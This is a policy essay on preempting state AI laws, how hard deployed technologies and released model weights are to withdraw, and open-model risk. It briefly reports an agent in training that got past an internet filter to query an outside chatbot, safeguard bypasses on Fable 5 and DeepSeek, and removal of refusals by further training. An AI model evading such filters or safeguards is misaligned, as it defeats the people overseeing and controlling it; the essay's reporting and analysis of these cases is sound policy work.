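Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Since 2025 Congress has considered using it to stop the states from regulating AI for a fixed period, much as Thierer's "learning period" would. Republicans attached a ten-year plan, whose chief Senate supporter was Cruz, to a budget bill. States that enforced AI rules would have lost federal money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that removed the plan from the bill. Butler (2025), who directs EPIC and opposes preemption, recalls in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* that Cruz called the idea "not at all dead" in September.

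The administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. By May 2026 several parts of the order had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Informal pressure worked better in Utah. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state Senate after the White House told a state Senate leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

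In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the draft would override state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but not laws on their use, and this part would expire after three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors.

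Critics objected to the ban despite its end date. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states predicted that technology companies would also use the provision in court against other state measures.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Its ban on state law is narrower but has no end date. The text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and reports of safety incidents. States keep their power over general law, the use of AI, the protection of minors and their own purchases.

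| Proposal | What states could no longer do | When the ban would end |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Enforce most AI rules of their own without losing federal money | After ten years |
| Draft of June 2026 | Regulate how developers build models | After three years, unless Congress renewed it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports | Never, unless Congress repealed it |
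| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones | Final text not yet published |

The last row reflects a change of direction. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline with what she calls "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The outline would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

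As of early December the bill had passed neither chamber. In September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January expires, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in a new Congress in which Democrats control both chambers. They will also need the signature of a president who has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", or enough votes to override his veto, which they don't have.

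A permanent ceiling stops states from responding to a danger that Congress has overlooked. A floor leaves them free to respond, but they can't experiment with lighter rules, and companies may still face fifty different laws. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective", and that could be disputed for years if, for example, a state required fewer audits but published all of them.

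### The price of a fixed term

CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, made a more modest case to a Washington panel on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that some states require online services to verify users' ages while laws also restrict the personal data needed to do so, and that small companies may leave a state when they can't afford to comply.

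A temporary ban postpones this problem without solving it. In another invented example, a company can comply with a rule by paying a contractor 4 a year, or by building its own system for 10 and running it for 1 a year. If the rule will certainly end after three years, the contractor is cheaper, costing 12 in total instead of 13. If there is more than about an 11% chance that legislators will renew the rule for another three years, building the system at once is cheaper on average. So an end date discourages long-term investment only if firms believe the rule will end then. If they expect renewal, they invest, and then, like the large company that had already paid to comply, they may have a reason to lobby for it.

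Three years is also a long time to ban rules on a technology that changes this fast. In little more than a year, the leading models outgrew the tasks that METR uses to measure them. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said on the panel, objecting to the term in the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to the ceiling in the July bill, which has no end date.

If terms were shorter and Congress had to renew a ban or a rule every year, it would be debating the renewal before much evidence had come in, and it would often miss the deadline. Colorado needed three sessions to replace one law, and neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

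The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem in emergencies by putting a short time limit on the order instead of the law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. This partly addresses Bostrom's worry that officials would keep extending a brief pause, because they would have to make their case again each time.

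The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A Commerce Department official would review that threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation, as DeepSeek's R1 suggests they may, only Congress could bring those models under the law. A trigger-based rule would avoid this problem if its test were reliable.

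It also matters which parts of a law expire together. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the June draft's audit and transparency duties would end after three years along with the ban on state laws, whereas Obernolte's office mentions an end date only for the ban. If only the ban expired, developers who wanted one national standard would have to ask Congress to renew it and offer something in return. If both expired, safety advocates would also have to seek renewal to keep the federal duties, and developers who preferred no federal audits could let both lapse and deal with the states.

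## How hard deployed technologies are to withdraw

Colorado replaced its AI Act before anyone had to comply with it, so hardly any firm had come to depend on the old version. People who want restraint say deployed AI systems are different because users start building on them at once and removing them gets harder every month. David Collingridge made the same argument about technology in general more than 40 years ago.

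### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology, and that usually one of the two is missing. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, which everybody can see today, when "control has become costly and slow."

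Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help, because nobody can list the possible outcomes early on. He advised choosing technologies for which mistakes are easy to correct. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply", the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can end that damage quickly and at little expense.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), explain what this meant in practice. A country should prefer many small power stations to a few huge ones, and keep several kinds of technology available. If the cost of a correction is unknown, it should choose the option with low fixed costs, so that it loses less if the choice is wrong. Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, partly because small units give up economies of scale. This expense is much like Sunstein's premium for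 keeping a choice open.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

Sunk investment is the simplest reason deployed technologies are hard to withdraw. Suppose an old plant's construction cost works out to 4 a year and the plant costs 6 a year to run, while a new kind of plant would cost 9 a year in all. The new kind is cheaper overall, but the owner has already paid to build the old plant and will keep it as long as running it costs less than 9 a year.

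Technologies also come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. Replacing petrol cars affects filling stations, refineries, garages and the suburbs that people built assuming everyone would drive.

Consumers' habits then make the original choice look correct. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they build extra capacity. Consumers get used to plentiful power and use more of it, and the planners conclude that their forecast was right.

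Finally, organisations that depend on a technology for income defend it. They can hire more experts than their critics can, and keep inconvenient facts secret. Competition may make this worse, because rivals focus on improving the same product and stop looking for alternatives.

Collingridge thought the danger was greatest where equipment takes years to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on special infrastructure. Data centres fit that description, so if Collingridge is right, withdrawing AI from an economy should be very hard. Withdrawing a single model should be fairly easy, because the same data centres can run another model just as easily.

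### Objections to the dilemma

Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's remedy requires knowledge that Collingridge said nobody has. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor or correct, so advice to take the most corrigible path would have been useless. He adds that every choice closes some options and opens others, so the number of options means little unless people can tell which ones they will want. Some mistakes are also trivial, so making them easy to correct is a waste.

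The redwood example supports Croy here, since the option had value only because the standing forest might have turned out to be very valuable. But he doesn't reject the remedy. He thinks most technologies fall between total ignorance of their effects and knowledge that comes too late to act on. An engineer in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of petrol cars. So developers should include some corrigible designs among those they pursue, and spend more on corrigibility as the likely dangers become clearer.

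Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely discuss his remedy. They also think he left out politics. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but he didn't explain how to identify them in advance or how they could get their way against powerful firms.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Leaded petrol suggests that a technology can be hard to withdraw even when its dangers are known early. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, although doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then found no good grounds for prohibition, and sales resumed in 1926.

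The committee had asked for more research at public expense. Instead, industry paid for most of it over the next four decades, and the toxicologist Robert Kehoe did much of the work. Genus and Stirling report that his findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure, which is why Collingridge named the domination of a field by a few experts after him. Regulators in 1926 had a pause and a plausible warning, but nobody independent to investigate it. This is the best historical support for Winter and Bullock's view that governments should build expertise first.

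The withdrawal of leaded petrol was slow, as Collingridge would have expected. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first limits in 1973, but the US ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect only in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

But removing lead from petrol cost less than the long delay suggests. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year. It estimated the cost at roughly $600 million in 1986, or about half a cent for every gallon of petrol Americans bought, and the benefits at several times as much. Dependence between technologies had earlier kept lead in use, but catalytic converters made it much easier to remove. Carmakers had fitted them to most new American cars since 1975, and lead ruins them, so every new car added to the demand for unleaded fuel.

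The average level of lead in young American children's blood fell by about three-quarters between the late 1970s and 1990, partly because food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans. But children who already had brain damage did not recover, and the lead is still in the soil beside busy roads.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, left the market faster. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries largely stopped making them by 1996, and the rest followed by 2010. Only a few companies made CFCs, and those companies could sell the substitutes. In both cases, ending sales was much easier than repairing the damage. CFCs last for decades, and scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

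### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model in minutes. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around GPT-4o, and about 27% described an emotional bond. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Lai warns that the posts came from only 381 accounts and that people writing for an audience may exaggerate. The posts show that some users depended strongly on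 the model, but not how common this was.

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded, although users protested again. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that newer models now let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April.

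Software developers could use some versions of GPT-4o for longer. But Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, points out that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users had used, and cut off developers' access to it on 17 February. OpenAI could presumably restore it, as it did in August 2025, but users can't. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to build an imitation by training a model on the original's answers.

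The episode partly supports both sides. OpenAI needed about six months, a better substitute and a second attempt to retire one model that few people still used, but it did retire the model, against the wishes of the most attached users. Their losses are hard to count because OpenAI regarded some of that attachment as a fault. According to Wu, the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.

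### Withdrawals that governments set off

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 without notice. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking.

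Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June, 18 days later. Customers got the model back the next day. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, so most customers had a fallback. Fable 5 was also one of its newest models, and few firms can have built much around it.

Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic added a filter to the restored model that blocks the hacking technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more coding requests that are harmless, which then go to an older model. BridgeMind, a testing group, said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, though nobody has independently verified the figure.

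China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. As that date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom agents with humanlike personas, according to the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). A draft that the Chinese internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to monitor for emotional dependence and intervene.

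This case is closer to what a government would do about a dangerous use of AI. The rules cover a kind of service, so switching to a newer model or a competitor in China doesn't solve the user's problem. Research on how these users coped would therefore be more useful to regulators than another study of GPT-4o.

### Pauses before release

Developers also paused some of their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and *Path to Astra* (2026) records that it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

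OpenAI's next pause had no end date. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved the public release of a model planned for October, Reuters reported.

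These pauses show that a leading developer can stop, even in a race, and the August ones were short. They are weak evidence about withdrawing a deployed model, because no customer yet depended on the unfinished ones. They also don't settle the argument about pauses that never end, since each company could restart when it liked.

### What remains after the switch is off

The changes people made because of a model remain after it is turned off. A firm that used AI to write its software still has the software, but may have nobody who understands it. A firm that dismissed its translators has to hire and train new ones.

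OpenAI moves old ChatGPT conversations to its newer models automatically, so users keep the text but continue with a different model. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from the #Keep4o movement and concluded that a newer version may not replace what users have built up over long use. Everyone in the sample had joined the protest, so the finding describes the users who lost most. Lai cites research on the closure of Soulmate, an AI companion app. Some users rebuilt their companion on another service, while others felt it belonged to that app alone and mourned it as dead.

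Companies that build products on a hosted model get more warning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises them at least six months before it retires a generally available model, and it gave a full year for one widely used developer tool. Those periods roughly indicate how long OpenAI thinks its customers need to migrate. But the promise does not apply when safety requires a faster retirement, which is the situation that matters most for regulation. Customers of a dangerous model would probably be treated as Fable 5's customers were.

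Each time OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew one of these models, users could switch to another that did most of the same tasks. These cases therefore show that users usually depend only modestly on any single hosted model. They are almost no help in predicting what would happen if a government had to withdraw all models above some level of ability. They also do not apply to models with released weights, because no developer can switch those off.

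### Measuring dependence

The invented example based on Gans's model, with a benefit of 10 a period and a 35% chance of damage of 30, assumed that withdrawal was either free or impossible. Suppose instead that withdrawing AI from the whole economy costs *c* on top of the lost benefit. If a share *x* of the economy uses AI in the first period, the plan is worth

$$-0.5+6.5x-0.35\,c\,x^2$$

Wider use makes the planner more likely to discover the harm and also means there is more AI to withdraw, which is why *x* is squared in the last term. If *c* is 20 or more, the planner would rather accept the harm than withdraw AI, so the choice is effectively irreversible.

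| Cost of withdrawal (*c*) | Best share to start with | Value of that plan | Waiting is better if a lab would catch more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 | 93% of harms |
| 5 | 100% | 4.3 | 68% |
| 10 | 93% | 2.5 | 43% |
| 15 | 62% | 1.5 | 29% |
| 20 or more | 46% | 1.0 | 22% |

If tests caught 75% of harms, deploying immediately would be better only if *c* were below about 3.6, roughly a third of one period's benefit.

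To estimate *c*, researchers would have to compare an organisation's performance after losing AI with its performance before it ever adopted AI. Suppose a clinic treated 100 patients a week without AI and 130 with it. If it goes back to 100 the day the system stops, it has lost a benefit but doesn't depend on the system, and *c* is zero. If it has cut staff in the meantime, falls to 70 and takes 40 weeks to climb steadily back to 100, it loses 600 patients' worth of treatment, or six weeks of its old output. As a formula, with *y*₀ for output before adoption, *y*(*t*) for output *t* weeks after the loss and *T* for the week it recovers,

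$$c=\int_0^{T}\big(y_0-y(t)\big)\,dt$$

Some of the data may already exist. Anthropic's records from June 2026 would show how quickly Fable 5's customers moved to another model, and customers' own records would show how far their work fell behind. Hospitals, banks and public offices could provide more data through yearly drills in which they do part of their work without AI for a week. EU law has required banks to keep exit plans for critical technology suppliers since January 2025, so regulators there could ask banks to test those plans.

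Each drill should measure the output lost when one model is withdrawn separately from the output lost when all of them are. If both losses stay near zero for several years, the fear of entrenchment is exaggerated and regulators have time to learn from use. If organisations replace one model easily but lose more output each year in the drills without any models, Collingridge's worry applies to AI as a whole, and the yearly figures would show how quickly changing course is becoming harder.

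## Whether released model weights close off later choices

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o and bring it back because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw it from everyone, because people can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and share copies. They can also remove its safeguards by training it further. A release "cannot feasibly be reversed", according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency. A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but users who already have one can still share it. The French company Mistral published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

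Governments can still make a published model harder to use. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so officials could press cloud companies to stop hosting one, which would cut off most ordinary users but not an army or a criminal group with its own computers. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. But this power fades with time. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

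Released model weights can't be recalled, but the danger they pose can shrink over time. If a model can find flaws in today's software, it becomes less dangerous as engineers fix them. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer, because the human immune system can't be patched the way software can.

### What the next release adds

Whether releasing a model's weights closes off later choices depends on which models are already public. Publishing the first downloadable model at a given level of capability ends every government's chance to keep that capability out of general circulation. Once such a model is public, withholding an equally capable one protects almost nobody.

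NTIA built this reasoning into its definition of marginal risk. A risk counts only if it exceeds the risk from similar models with private weights, from other technologies such as search engines, and, for decisions about restricting a release, from weights that are already public. The agency added that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

Some releases in early 2026 added very little capability, as measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in January, scored 148.2. Two weeks later its rival Z.ai published GLM-5, which scored only 146.6. In April Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, and 13 days later Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, so it added at most 1.7 points, well within the margin of error. However, a model can improve a lot at one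 skill without raising its overall score much, and small gains add up over successive releases.

Judging each release separately can also miss part of the loss. Suppose defenders with early access to a closed model need six months to fix the flaws it can find, and each month that attackers have an open equivalent before then causes a loss of 10 units. Company A could publish an equivalent after four months, and company B after five.

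| Who waits until month six | Months of exposure | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 2 | 20 |
| Only A | 1 | 10 |
| Only B | 2 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

A's release adds a loss of 10 if B is going to publish anyway, while B's release adds nothing if A is going to publish anyway. A regulator who added these figures would count a loss of 10, but the two companies together cause a loss of 20. Each can truthfully point to the other as a reason not to wait, as frontier model developers can when asked to slow down.

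### How far open models trail

The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of about three months.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that need an expert. The second consists of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

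GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and the results don't show whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

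More recent tests suggest that the gap on hacking has not closed. Kimi K3 became the best open model at hacking in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, and Epoch put the lag at six to seven months.

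All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones, perhaps partly because open models do worse when testers run them through outside services. If the same is true of Epoch's general index, its four-month gap would be closer to eight months.

An average is also a poor guide to sudden advances. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed models from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. By the marginal argument, the first open model to match those two would matter far more than the tenth.

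### Why NTIA chose to monitor

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked for advice on open weights. NTIA received 332 public comments and published a report in July 2024 that compares three policies, each of which could rule out some later choices.

| Policy | What it might close off | What it keeps open |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict releases now | Outside research on open models, and investment and talent that might move abroad | Control over abilities nobody has published yet |
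| Monitor and prepare | Control over any dangerous model that appears before the government acts | The power to restrict later models |
| Accept or promote openness | Control over dangerous models, and the government's ability to understand their risks | Research, competition and access for small firms |

NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It also thought a ban would limit how much evidence could be gathered. This approach accepts some irreversible releases to learn about later ones. That is sensible as long as each release has a small effect, which is true of most releases according to the marginal argument.

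NTIA admits in its report that the weakness of this plan is that evidence of a danger might arrive only after somebody has released a model that poses it. To address this, NTIA proposed studying the strongest closed models, since open models tend to match them within months or years, and tracking the lag between the two.

The option to restrict is therefore valuable only if the government can act within the lag of four to seven months. Ordinary legislation is too slow for that; the EU took about eight months just to postpone its high-risk duties. An agency that already had the power to hold back a model, or a trigger-based rule, could act in time, but the United States had neither in 2024. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

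President Trump revoked the order behind the report six months after its publication. Some of the monitoring happened anyway, including the joint test of Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits.

The evidence has also changed since 2024, when NTIA wrote that no existing model helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did, and that the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six versions for roughly $1,000 each. That same month the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber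 capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Neither finding proves that the hackers needed open weights, because they might have done the same with a closed model or older tools. But evidence on hacking has begun to appear, and in both cases it came after the weights were public.

### Chinese developers begin to hold back

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, and some have become more cautious. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft might also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba then withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, while Tencent and Moonshot made theirs less capable of hacking.

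On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy based on the marginal argument. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company would rate each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing its weights |
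|---|---|
| Below the best open model | Routine assessment |
| At least equal to the best open model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, mitigation and approval |
| At or above the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

DeepSeek would test these models without the filters that protect its own website, since anyone running the weights could leave the filters out. The policy is strictest for the releases that would close off the most later choices. But the limit for its lowest tier rises whenever another company publishes a stronger model. If a rival released a dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish one almost as dangerous after only a routine assessment. This is acceptable under the marginal argument, although a second developer's version might be cheaper or easier to run and so reach more people.

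DeepSeek's commitment to the policy is uncertain. The Chinese outlet Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from the company's website, according to its article, republished by 凤凰网 as *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

### The dependence that restrictions might create

Opponents of restricting open models think restrictions would also close off choices. A business that builds on a hosted model depends on the model developer's prices and decisions, as Anthropic's customers found when Fable 5 disappeared without notice. The provider of an open model "can't change or deprecate" it, as AISI puts it, so the inability to recall a released model, which alarms regulators, also protects its users. Canada's 2026 AI strategy presents open models as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

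Opponents also fear that if American companies stopped publishing weights, developers around the world would build their tools and products on Chinese models and might not return. In the week to 3 December 2026, Chinese companies' models generated 73% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, compared with 19% for American ones. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relays a CNBC report, gives these figures and describes Amazon's first open-weight model as part of an American effort to win developers over.

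These numbers are weak evidence of a permanent shift. OpenRouter is designed to make switching between models easy, so its users could leave Chinese models as quickly as they adopted them. UA.News also cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that puts American models' share of app downloads at 81% in the third quarter of 2026. A stronger version of the worry, which concerns national leads, is that researchers and companies abroad would gain experience that American ones lost.

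Dependence on a few firms would also take time to develop, because a ban on new releases would leave the old models in circulation. A company could keep running GLM-5.3 for years, though the model would fall further behind the hosted ones. The harm from a mistaken ban would therefore start small and grow, and lifting the ban early would undo most of it. A mistaken release of the first dangerous model would do its damage at once, and no later decision would reverse it.

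That is an argument for narrow restrictions on the most dangerous models, not for a general ban. NTIA thought targeted restrictions might have smaller downsides than broad ones. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), even Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' weights, joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans in July 2026. A single country's restriction would still achieve little if developers elsewhere soon published an equally capable model.

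### Releasing in stages

A developer can postpone the irreversible step by widening access gradually. NTIA describes staged release as a way to identify risks at one level of access before moving to the next, and notes that useful research on each stage may take weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. OpenAI couldn't take back a size once it was published, but it could have stopped before releasing the next.

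Staged release works best while the model stays on the developer's servers. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. But the Firefox attacks show that a fix protects users only once it reaches their computers. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek is considering staged release for models that match or beat the best open ones but remain below the frontier.

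### Safeguards that survive further training

If a developer could permanently remove a dangerous ability before publishing a model, the release would still be irreversible but would close off far fewer later choices. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not permanently remove the ability, because anyone with the weights can often reverse the training easily. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

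Leaving dangerous material out of the original training has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the text they used to train several fairly small models. The models resisted relearning the knowledge even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of that material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use the dangerous information if somebody supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

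Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge, since much of it is also useful for writing ordinary software. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from training is a good compromise but "not perfect". Developers' claims that their safeguards are durable also need outside checks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that a test can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

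### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Testers could record how long it takes, in each risk area, for another developer to publish a model that matches the leading open one. If the gap is usually a month or two, one company's decision to withhold its weights achieves little unless others do the same, but if it is half a year, a single decision to publish closes off many later choices.

Cyberattack investigators could report which model the attackers used and whether they had first tried a closed model and failed. Repeated attacks that only the newest open models could support would be strong evidence that releases add risk. If attackers mostly used older models or ordinary tools, the added risk is probably small.

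AISI or CAISI could also give experts a fixed budget to restore the hacking skills that Tencent and Moonshot say they reduced in their models. If restoring them cost nearly as much as training a new model, developers could publish capable models without giving attackers much help. If it took only a few days, a model with reduced hacking skills would be no safer than one that kept them.

Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model's weights tests the opposite fear, that keeping weights closed locks customers in. Companies that had planned to run the model themselves must now choose another open model, rent Alibaba's version or go to an American supplier. A survey a year from now could show what they chose and what the change cost. If most moved to another open model within weeks, withholding the strongest weights does little to lock customers in. If they moved to hosted models and rebuilt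 their products around them, each further year without strong open models would make that dependence harder to undo.

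## Whether a lost AI lead can be regained

Critics of limits on open models fear that customers who switch to Chinese models will not come back. Opponents of slowing AI development similarly fear that a country that loses its lead will not regain it.

How serious a lost lead is depends on whether the country led in model quality, computing power, advanced chip manufacturing, or use of AI across its economy. A slowdown like the one Amodei proposes would directly hold back only the development of models. Companies could still build data centres and chip factories, and hospitals and offices could still adopt existing AI.

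### First place among models

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and none of these 17 models led for 100 days.

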